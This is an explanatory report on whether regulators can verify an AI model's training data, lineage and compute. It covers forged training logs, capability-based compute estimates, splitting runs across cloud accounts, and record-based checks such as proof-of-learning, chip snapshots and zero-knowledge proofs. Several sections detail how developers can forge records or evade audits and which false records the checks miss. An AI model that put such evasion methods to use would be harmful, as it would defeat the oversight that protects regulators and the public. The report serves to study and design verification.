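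A verifier who repeats each step and tolerates small deviations would accept the altered log, so the same model would have one valid record with the person's data and one without. This is called forging. Thudi and colleagues proved that if both datasets come from the same source, suitable replacements become almost certain to exist as batches grow, because the averages of two large random samples tend to be close. They conclude that no property of the weights can prove that a developer didn't use certain data, so only an audit of the training process could support such a claim.

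Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, applied forging to membership inference. When a test identifies an example as training data, the developer responds with a forged log that omits it. The log counted as a valid refutation if its batches led to nearly the same weights and membership tests gave the same results on the resulting model. In experiments on image classifiers of up to 5.75 million parameters, the researchers could refute membership for at least 98.8% of examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. The five tests they tried included LiRA, the strong method that Hayes and colleagues later ran on language models.

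The method fails for unusual examples. Suppose every picture but one has a black corner pixel, stored as 0. In logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per pixel, an example changes each weight in proportion to that pixel's value. Only the exceptional picture can change the corner weight, so no batch of other pictures can produce the same update. Kong and colleagues prove a general version of this for logistic regression trained on one example at a time. It may also be harder to deny having trained on an unusual text than on a routine one, although they did not test language models.

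They argue that a forged log is enough to raise a reasonable doubt. It does rebut an accuser who claims certainty, but it shows only that an innocent history is possible, not that it is likely. Suppose that equal numbers of possible data orders include and exclude the disputed picture, and that 1,000 of those that include it lead to weights this close to the model's, compared with 10 of those that exclude it. If the developer picked the order at random, the likelihood ratio is 100 in favour of inclusion. The developer can find one of the 10, even though ordinary training would rarely end there, because it already has the log of the true run.

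### How good are the forgeries?

A verifier has to tolerate some deviation because rounding errors can differ between runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether forged updates could go undetected within this noise. They trained four small networks on tables, images and text, repeated the recorded steps ten times, and measured the distance between the recomputed and the saved weights.

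This distance was never much above 0.000001 with 32-bit numbers, but it reached about 0.0006 with bfloat16. When existing forging methods had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise in 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit training, and about 100 times the noise in bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the noise first would easily have caught these forgeries.

Replacing one example in a large batch is easier, because the others still determine most of the average. With one example replaced in a batch of 100, the closest forgeries in bfloat16 had errors of about one to ten times the noise. In the other formats, the errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. The error was smallest when the model already predicted the replaced example well, because such an example hardly changes the weights and almost any other well-predicted example can replace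 it. Good replacements were harder to find early in training, when most examples still have large effects.

This is less reassuring than the headline result for language models, because developers often train them in bfloat16 with batches of millions of tokens, and a given text may appear only once. Those conditions resemble the case in which the forgeries came closest to the noise. But the largest network in the experiments had 5.7 million parameters, so the results don't establish what the error would be for a model a thousand times larger. Removing a whole archive would also require forging many steps, any of which could reveal the forgery.

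The verifier's tolerance for deviation is also a problem. Suliman and colleagues found no deviation when they repeated the training on the same chip with the software in a deterministic mode. Between two different chips in that mode, the deviation was about 0.000001. A verifier who sets the tolerance at 0.00000001, the normal noise on one chip, would reject an honest trainer's log from the other chip. Earlier work by Baluta and colleagues required zero deviation, which makes sense only if the verifier has the original chip and software.

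All of these comparisons require the weights saved during training. An inspector who has only the finished model can't repeat any of the training steps, and so can't detect even a crude forgery this way.

### What a perfect forgery would require

An exact forgery would give the same update as the original batch, apart from ordinary hardware noise. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that this is impossible when each batch contains one example. The first layer's gradients usually determine the example, because each weight's gradient is its unit's bias gradient times the corresponding input. If a unit's bias gradient is 2 and two of its weight gradients are 6 and 10, the inputs were 6/2 = 3 and 10/2 = 5.

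Larger batches mix several examples, and different mixtures can have the same average. The paper proves that infinitely many exact replacements exist if:

d · b > h · (d + b)

Here *d* is the number of inputs, *b* is the batch size and *h* is the width of the first hidden layer. For MNIST pictures with 784 pixels, a batch of 32 and 8 hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so replacements exist. With 100 hidden units, the batch would need at least 115 pictures to meet the condition.

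But these replacements can have any real numbers as pixel values, whereas an ordinary image file allows only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find replacements that are valid images, and they conjecture that the search is infeasible. Text has a similar restriction, because every token must come from a fixed vocabulary.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question by calculating how rare good replacements are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of suitable examples shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance ε. Under broader assumptions, their bound is proportional to:

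ε^((d − r)/2)

Again *d* is the number of inputs, and *r* depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10²⁰. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need very unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

The bound does not fully support that conclusion. A copy of the disputed picture with one pixel slightly changed gives nearly the same gradient and looks ordinary. Such copies make up a tiny fraction of the space of possible pictures, but a forger who has the original can make one directly and doesn't need to find it by chance.

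### Different weights, similar behaviour

Two models can also behave alike without sharing weights, but this matters mainly to inspectors who see only outputs. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) measured how much of the training history shows in ordinary text. The researchers had each model continue the openings of up to a million web pages, then trained two classifiers to identify which model wrote each text. One classifier used only word frequencies, and the other was a small language model.

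The second classifier was right 85.0% of the time on six public models with about 7 billion parameters each, compared with 16.7% for guessing. These models differed in data, design and training all at once. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.1% accuracy when choosing among five models.

Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens and varied one thing at a time. Each comparison has three models, so guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

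| What differed between the three models | Word frequencies | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (0.5, 1 or 3 billion) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Starting weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The word-frequency classifier did about as well when only the data order differed as when the starting weights differed too. Data order therefore seems to affect a model's word choice more than its random starting weights do. Order also had an effect in fine-tuning, where three copies of one pretrained model, trained on the same examples in different orders, were still distinguishable 40.3% of the time.

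The 39.9% accuracy is for a single text, and combining guesses across many texts would be more reliable. If the classifier picked the right model for 40% of texts and each of the other two for 30%, then over 1,000 independent texts from one model, the right model would lead each of the others by about 100 votes, or 3.8 standard deviations.

These traces faded with more training. Suzuki and colleagues continued training to 1 trillion tokens and tested the models at six points along the way. Accuracy fell whether the models differed only in data order or only in starting weights. They attribute this to models increasingly approaching the same distribution of text when trained long enough on the same data. They plot the decline without giving exact values, and don't claim that accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Still, the output of a model trained for a long time probably reveals less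 about its seed and data order than that of a briefly trained one.

The classifiers were also trained on text from the models they had to tell apart, an advantage an inspector would lack. To check whether a developer used a particular seed, the inspector would first have to train a reference model with that seed on the same data.

Models that behave similarly may still carry evidence of different training histories in their weights. A test such as SeedPrint can use chosen inputs to look for much fainter patterns than a classifier finds in ordinary writing. Lee and colleagues' relearning test could distinguish models that behaved alike.

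### The whole history and the disputed part

Nobody will reconstruct a complete training history from the weights, with every text in its original order. But disputes are usually about one part of the history, and all the plausible histories may agree on that part. Suppose an inspector has narrowed the possibilities down to five, again with invented figures:

| Ancestor | Further training tokens | Disputed book in the data | Probability of the evidence |
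|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 400 billion | Yes | 0.020 |
| Llama 2 | 400 billion | No | 0.020 |
| Llama 2 | 600 billion | Yes | 0.018 |
| Llama 2 | 600 billion | No | 0.018 |
| None | 2 trillion | No | 10⁻¹² |

The inspector can't choose between the first four histories. If those four are equally plausible beforehand, the likelihood ratio between 400 and 600 billion tokens is only about 1.1, and the inspector learns almost nothing about the book. But all four begin with Llama 2, and the likelihood ratio between having that ancestor and having none is about 2×10¹⁰, so the evidence strongly supports that lineage even though it leaves the full history undetermined.

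The weights of CodeLlama and Llemma clearly indicate that both models come from Llama 2, but they don't reveal the order of the models' training texts.

Forging, too, puts only part of the history in doubt. By definition, the forged log keeps the same starting weights and the same saved weights at every step, so it doesn't help a developer in a dispute over lineage. If the replacement batches are also the same size as the originals, the formula 6 · P · D gives the same training compute for both logs, so forging doesn't help in a dispute over compute either.

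Even in a dispute over data, a forged log's usefulness depends on what the accuser claims. If the log replaces a newspaper article with a lightly edited copy, the developer can use it to deny having trained on the original file, but not to deny having trained on the article's content, which is in both versions.

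## Can training compute be inferred from what a model can do?

A forged training log leaves the compute total unchanged, but a developer can also declare too small a total. The weights file doesn't record the number of training tokens, and an inspector can't reliably infer it from spectral exponents or rounding damage. But capable models have usually taken a lot of compute to train, so a strong model with a small declared total looks suspicious.

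### From a score to a compute estimate

GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes the pattern behind this argument, which is that models get predictably better at their training task, such as predicting the next word, as training compute grows. The inspector needs a similar rule for general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, derived one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that together best predict the scores. GPT-4's capability number is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

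Among models that share a training recipe, they take capability C to grow with the logarithm of compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures how good the recipe is. Only three families had enough data to estimate *k*: Meta's first Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 · ln 10 ≈ 0.39, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

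An inspector can use the formula to estimate training compute from a score. If a reference model took 10²⁴ FLOP and a suspect model with the same recipe scores 0.39 higher, the estimate for the suspect model is about 10²⁵ FLOP. But *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and the same gap implies 26 times the compute at 0.12 and 7 times at 0.20. Estimating is harder for a model from another developer or a later year, because the inspector doesn't know *b*, and a better recipe raises the score just as more compute would.

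### How fast a capability gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better data contribute to it too. They disagree widely about the rate.

An earlier paper led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), put algorithmic progress at about a factor of 3 per year. The researchers started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters and training tokens. They let each parameter and token count for more in later years, and calculated how fast their contribution had to grow to explain the falling error of models from 2012 to 2023. The result covers pretraining only.

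Ho and colleagues more recently estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year. They fixed *k* at 0.168 and calculated *b* for the leading models, excluding those known to be distilled. They found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. Using Llama 2's value of *k* gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1's gives 20. Including the statistical error for each family widens the range to between 1 and 50.

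The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) picked several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to their compute and release dates. The compute needed to reach a level fell 16-fold a year by the median slope, and about 60-fold by an average weighted by his confidence in each level.

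These slopes are erratic. The rate was 2 times a year at one level and 30,000 at another, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute. A commenter objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both and got rates of 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter also argued that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and that test questions leak into more training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. His overall judgement is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

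The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figure is for catching up, which means reaching a level that someone else has already reached, using existing models where they help. The other two are meant to isolate the effect of better training methods. Scher's measurements are noisy, but his figure is the relevant one for an inspector who asks how little compute a developer could have needed to match an older model.

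Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three estimates and offers a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table shows how much compute a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take two years later at each rate. Each result is 10²⁵ divided by the square of the yearly factor, which assumes the same rate in both years.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Compute two years later (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) |
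|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 1.1×10²⁴ | 2.4×10²¹ to 4.4×10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.8×10²³ | 4×10²¹ to 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 10²³ | 4×10²¹ to 2.5×10²⁴ |
| Scher, median and weighted average | 16 and 60 | 3.9×10²² and 2.8×10²¹ | |
| Scher, overall judgement | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.5×10²² | 2.5×10²⁰ to 2.5×10²⁴ |

The central estimates differ by a factor of 400. Suppose a developer declares 5×10²² FLOP for such a model, half the European Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. That is about 1/22 of the central estimate at a rate of 3 times a year, but slightly more than the central estimate at 16 times a year. Every interval in the table includes the declared figure, so the inspector can't reject it.

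Over shorter periods, people who disagree about the method can still make similar forecasts. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model with about the same score would be 1.9×10²³ FLOP, and his critic predicted 3×10²³. Even for that one year, Scher's 80% interval spans a factor of 100. Checking either forecast requires compute figures that many developers don't publish.

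A single yearly factor may also be the wrong way to describe gains in training efficiency. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. If gains grow with scale like this, a rate measured on small models is of little use for estimating the gains in large ones.

### Other ways to reach the same score

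If training efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by changes in architecture alone, and attributes much of the progress to better data, including text generated by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, as does the 13% calculated earlier for a student of the same size.

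Reinforcement learning can also raise scores with little additional training compute. Epoch AI's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as about ten times more training compute would have achieved. Some of that gain comes from the extra computation they use when answering. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model scores higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

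Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that tools such as web search and coding environments also raise performance. Training a model on the test questions raises its score more than its ability.

An inspector can control for some of this by writing new questions, withholding tools and limiting the length of answers. Better data, reinforcement learning and distillation are harder to control for because they change the weights themselves, and no choice of questions can separate their effects from those of a longer training run.

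### What a compute rule counts

Even a perfect estimate of the compute behind a model might not answer the legal question, because rules count only some of it. For the 10²³ threshold, the European Commission counts computation that directly updates the weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold it uses a broader cumulative total:

| Contribution to the model's ability | Must the provider count it toward 10²⁵? |
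|---|---|
| Weight updates, including those in reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Training behind inherited or merged weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a distillation teacher | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
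| Research that only taught the developers a better method | No |

The total covers work before deployment, so longer answers to users' questions don't add to it either.

Suppose the earlier 70-billion-parameter teacher, whose training took 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, generates 10 trillion tokens. The developer keeps the best trillion and uses them to train a new 8-billion-parameter student from scratch. Generating the text takes 2 × 7×10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 1.4×10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes 4.8×10²². If the text stays private, the developer must count both, about 1.45×10²⁴. If someone else had already published the same trillion tokens, the total would be 4.8×10²², about a thirtieth as much. With the teacher's training included, the compute behind the student is about 7.7×10²⁴. The student has the same weights and abilities in every case, so no test of the model could show which total applies.

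The one-third rule for companies that modify somebody else's model has a similar gap. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company that doesn't know the original training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, about 3.3×10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the compute quickly changed what a model could do. A large change in ability is therefore poor evidence that the company exceeded the limit.

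### Splitting one run into several

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers who split or disguise computing jobs to avoid regulation. They call this compute structuring, after the splitting of bank transfers to stay below a reporting limit. In the simplest version, a developer splits a run of 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP into four successive runs of 3×10²⁴, each on a different cloud account. Each later run starts from the weights saved by the previous one.

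The final weights don't show that a run was split between two accounts, because each training step depends only on the current weights, the optimizer's stored averages, the next batch and the learning rate. If the second account loads all of these, it takes the same next step as the first would have. Apart from rounding differences between chips, the final weights match those from an unbroken run. Resetting the optimizer between runs might leave some trace, but ordinary training in several stages could leave the same one.

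Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total under the Commission's rule, because the compute used to train inherited weights still counts, but it does make the total easier to conceal. Seferis and Fist propose looking for split runs in cloud providers' records, by adding up successive jobs from the same customer and checking for large data transfers between simultaneous jobs. They consider this feasible if providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs. They analyzed scenarios rather than testing the method on real training runs, and they concede that it fails if separate clusters can train with almost no communication.

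The model's abilities reflect all four runs, so in principle they could be used to catch a developer who declares only the last one. But that declaration understates the training compute by a factor of four, or 0.168 · ln 4 ≈ 0.23 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The ten best models in their ranking were within about 0.2 of one another, although they came from several companies with different methods.

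### How firm is the floor?

It is easier to make a strong model look weak than the reverse. A developer can train a model to fail hard questions, and an inspector who sees only its answers may underestimate the compute behind it. With the weights, the inspector can try a little fine-tuning, which often brings back a suppressed ability, as Lee and colleagues found with Korean and arithmetic. A weak model, however, can't solve hard new problems on request. If a model does solve them, somebody paid for that ability, and the inspector can estimate a minimum:

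floor = least compute known to have produced the same ability ÷ allowance for better methods

Suppose that, of the known models of equal ability, the one trained with the least compute took 10²⁵ FLOP and came out three months ago. Progress of 3 times a year would reduce the compute needed to 7.6×10²⁴ FLOP by now, and progress of 60 times a year would reduce it to 3.6×10²⁴. A developer who declares 10²² FLOP is claiming a thousandfold improvement in three months, but even the top of Scher's interval, 200 times a year, allows less than a fourfold improvement in that time.

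The allowance also has to cover differences between developers. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. An inspector who used Grok 4 as the reference and allowed only for the passing of time would have set the floor for GPT-5 several times too high. Even with an allowance of 20, the floor in the example would be 5×10²³, still 50 times the declared total.

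No theorem sets the minimum compute needed to reach a given capability. Inspectors have to estimate it from what they know about other models, and a developer with an unpublished algorithm or an unusually good private dataset could use less. Distillation could also bring the total below the estimate if the teacher's training compute isn't counted. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't take a model beyond them, so the estimate should be more reliable for a model that outperforms all others, although the developer may have distilled it from a stronger model that it never released. For older capability levels, many possible teachers exist and methods have had longer to improve, so the minimum soon becomes too low to be useful.

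A model's abilities don't set an upper limit on its training compute. Developers can waste compute, so a mediocre model could have been trained with almost any amount more than the minimum needed for its abilities. A developer can therefore easily exaggerate how much compute it used, for instance to support a claim that it trained the model from scratch.

A model's capabilities can reveal that its declared training compute is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but not that a provider reported 9×10²⁴ FLOP instead of 1.2×10²⁵, even though only the second figure exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, and a provider above the threshold can use benchmark results to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. But an inspector enforcing a treaty that capped training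 compute itself would have to establish the total.

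## What must an inspector have besides the finished weights?

An inspector can't work out how much compute was used in training from the finished model alone, but can check a claimed total against training records if the developer had no chance to rewrite them. Upstage showed its checkpoints and logs only after Ko had accused it of copying, so a sceptic could still ask whether someone had edited them first.

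A commitment lets an inspector detect later changes to the training records. When training starts, the developer hands over a cryptographic hash of the planned data and settings, then adds hashes of the saved weights as the run proceeds. If the developer later changes a record, its hash will no longer match the original. The developer could still commit to a false record, so the inspector also needs ways to test whether the records are true.

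### Rerunning parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme, was designed to settle who owns a model. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and records the batches used. A verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the recorded batches, and checks that the result is close to the later one. Somebody who stole only the finished weights would not have the earlier checkpoints.

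The verifier has to rerun only a sample of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that reran everything would need as much compute as all the developers it audits. But a small sample can easily miss all the false segments. If 20 of 1,000 segments are false and the verifier reruns 10 at random, the chance of missing all 20 is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

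Researchers soon showed that false records could pass early versions of the scheme. A regulator also faces a harder opponent than an owner does, because a lying developer has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more compute to produce a false one than it used for the original training.

### Tying the record to the data

Choi and colleagues respond by taking two choices away from the developer: the starting weights and the order of the data. Both must come from a random seed computed from the data itself:

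seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ‖ joins codes end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data. If a forger swapped batches in the log but kept the saved weights, the log would no longer match the seed computed from its data. The forger would need a different dataset whose prescribed order matched the existing checkpoints, and Choi and colleagues argue that the only way to find one is to guess.

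The rule also lets a developer show that a model has no parent, because weights generated from the seed can't be someone else's trained weights. Comparing a finished model with a list of suspected parents can never show this. But *r* still allows about 4.3 billion seeds, so a developer could train several versions and release whichever scores best.

### Checking what the model has just learned

To test every segment without rerunning it, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. They define:

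memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the example

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.00. An example from the seventh segment might have a loss of 3.00 at checkpoint 6 and 2.90 at checkpoint 7, so its memorization rises from 0 to 0.10. That memorization then fades as training continues.

In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, memorization of each segment's text peaked on average at the next checkpoint. The effect was clearer in larger models, up to a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The new tests need only 1% of the data and would use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any segments the verifier reruns.

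The same measurement can show whether the developer skipped some of the declared data. Suppose 10% of unseen examples fall below a certain gain in memorization, but only 1% of examples the model trained on do. If the developer skipped half the segment, 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% of its examples fall below that gain. Dividing by 10% gives 55%, an upper estimate of the share skipped. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished complete segments from those with data missing, even when only 5% was missing. A high value is a reason to rerun the segment, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied.

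The method caught some kinds of false record and missed others:

| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Caught: the weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints had no memory of the earlier text |
| Made-up checkpoints between real ones | Caught: memorization didn't peak where it should, although the loss looked normal |
| Declared data that the developer skipped | Caught: too many examples showed little gain in memorization |
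| One segment with 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of another kind | Caught only because the weights moved unusually far |
| A modest amount of extra data in a few segments | Missed |
| A small direct change to the weights | Missed |

Undeclared data is the hardest case because the inspector can't test for text that nobody has supplied. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect copyright violations. They did not test whether it helps if an author supplies the disputed book, but it might, since the inspector could then look for a jump in memorization between two checkpoints instead of a faint trace in the finished model.

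The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer would have to fix the order of the training data before the data exist. Baker and colleagues call the defences powerful but note that the experiments so far are limited and new attacks remain possible.

### Snapshots taken on the chip

All of these records come from the developer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting independent evidence from the chips that do the training. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the work, copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory, and compute a hash of the copy. The developer would keep the copy, and the hash would go into protected storage on the chip or to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, the inspector would pick chips at random, read their hashes, and ask the developer for the matching weights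 and a training record that leads to them.

The developer can't change a hash taken in the middle of training by altering the finished model. If the developer later rotates the model, the old hash still matches only the unrotated weights, so the inspector gets weights in their original coordinates and can align the finished file with them. The snapshot has to be taken at a random time because a developer who knew the time could load other weights just before it.

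One chip usually holds only a slice of a large model, but a slice is enough to identify a run. A slice of a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible values even if each weight is rounded to a single bit.

An inspector wouldn't need to check many chips to catch a very large run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, enough for about 1.3×10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip in use has a 95% chance of recording at least one in a month. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip has a probability of 0.0403 × 0.95 ≈ 3.8% of revealing the run, so about 60 inspections spread over the year give a 90% chance of catching it. A run the size of GPT-3, at 3.1×10²³ FLOP, would need 10 of the chips, and a 90% chance of catching it would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

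The calculation guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the chosen threshold. To be sure of catching runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Shavit says this design still has unsolved problems, the most important being how to test reliably whether the training described in a record produced a given snapshot. When he wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. The system also misses small training runs, including much fine-tuning, and can't stop anyone from copying a finished model. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

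### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Both approaches require the developer to show confidential data and weights to somebody, or at least to load them onto computers that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using cryptography to let the developer prove, without revealing the inputs, that a calculation followed the declared procedure.

Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs of training seemed to require far too much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) review earlier systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. One system, which did not cover training, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed one input. Another took about 250 seconds to prove one step of training a low-rank adapter for a model of that size. Both proved a simplified fixed-point version of the calculation rather than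 the floating-point one the chips had performed. The paper cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that such methods would impose an overhead of about 500,000 times.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a developer can avoid most of this overhead by proving only a random sample of the training computation. Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and separate devices hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then chooses steps and individual numbers at random. The developer repeats those steps on ordinary chips and proves that the chosen numbers are correct and match the earlier hashes.

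The auditor would check a sample of 4,605 numbers from each table of results. If 1% of the table is wrong, the chance of missing every error is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the chance of missing every error is 63%. This sampling is very good at exposing a faked calculation but can easily miss a tiny alteration.

Repeating a step must give exactly the same bits, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. Enforcing this slowed a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that hashing would bring the total slowdown to about 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters. Nobody has measured the slowdown at that scale, and the estimate covers only one way of dividing a model among chips. For another common way, the existing settings that guarantee identical results reduce communication bandwidth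 by 64% to 89%.

If the plan worked, each proof could carry a running compute total and fail once the total passed a declared limit. A regulator could then tell whether a declared run had used 9×10²⁴ or 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, which no test of the finished model's abilities can show.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept of their design is about 36 months away. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. They also say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation behind each weight adjustment, for a network with even a million parameters. They presumably mean with real floating-point arithmetic, since some of the systems they review did prove training steps in simplified arithmetic. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the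 protocol.

### Marks planted by the owner

A developer worried about theft can plant evidence in the weights in advance. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a forensic watermark that records when and where a copy of a model was in use. The watermark encodes 128 bits, plus extra bits for correcting errors, as small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. Adding it took 0.1 seconds on one graphics chip.

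After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and the error correction recovered the full message. This fine-tuning was very light, about 1/400,000 of the further training that produced CodeLlama. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

If a thief reorders or rotates the marked layer, the owner has to align it with the original before reading the mark. A student model trained from scratch wouldn't carry the mark at all. A mark also doesn't help a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner decides what to plant.

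### Records against the three disguises

Training records work best against function-preserving transformations. In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier first checks that the record ends in exactly the weights under inspection. If the developer rotated the model's weights at the end of training, the record's last segment would contain a change that training on the declared data can't reproduce. The developer would either fail the check or have to declare the rotation, which would then hide nothing.

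The record must also include any further training, or it will end in the wrong weights. A developer who started from somebody else's model can't pass off the inherited weights as a random starting point, because the seed determines what the random weights should be.

Distillation is harder to expose. The training record of a student model trained from scratch accurately shows random starting weights and a set of training texts, but it needn't show where those texts came from. Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers to trace a sample of their data to its source and, for synthetic data, to supply the program that generated it. If the teacher model ran on monitored chips, snapshots could also capture its weights. But if the developer collected the text from another company's chatbot, snapshots of the developer's own chips would not contain the teacher's weights.

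### Runs that nobody declares

All these checks start from a run the developer has declared or a chip the inspector knows about. A secret run on unknown chips leaves the inspector no record to test. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for undeclared computing from the checking of declarations, and divide the search into two tasks: finding undeclared work in known data centres and finding hidden data centres.

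For known data centres, Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with the time the chips were busy, which power meters can help establish. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, declares a run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 9 days. If the chips were busy for 35 days, either most of the work is missing from the declaration or the run reached only 10% of peak speed. To tell which, the inspector needs to know what speed was achievable, and real figures range from below 1% to around 90% of peak. Baker and colleagues consider such measurements most suitable where a small amount of undeclared computing would be tolerable.

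To find hidden data centres, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory, study satellite images and rely on people who know about the project. Large projects involve many such people. The GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors and the Llama 3 paper names 529. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, none of which involves inferring a model's history from its finished weights. Three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The others are security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure properties such as power use.

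Harack and colleagues also focus on data centres. Their main scheme combines special verification hardware in each data centre with a jointly checked facility that can analyse confidential material. They judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their report lists "model fingerprint attestation" in an appendix, under other verification mechanisms.

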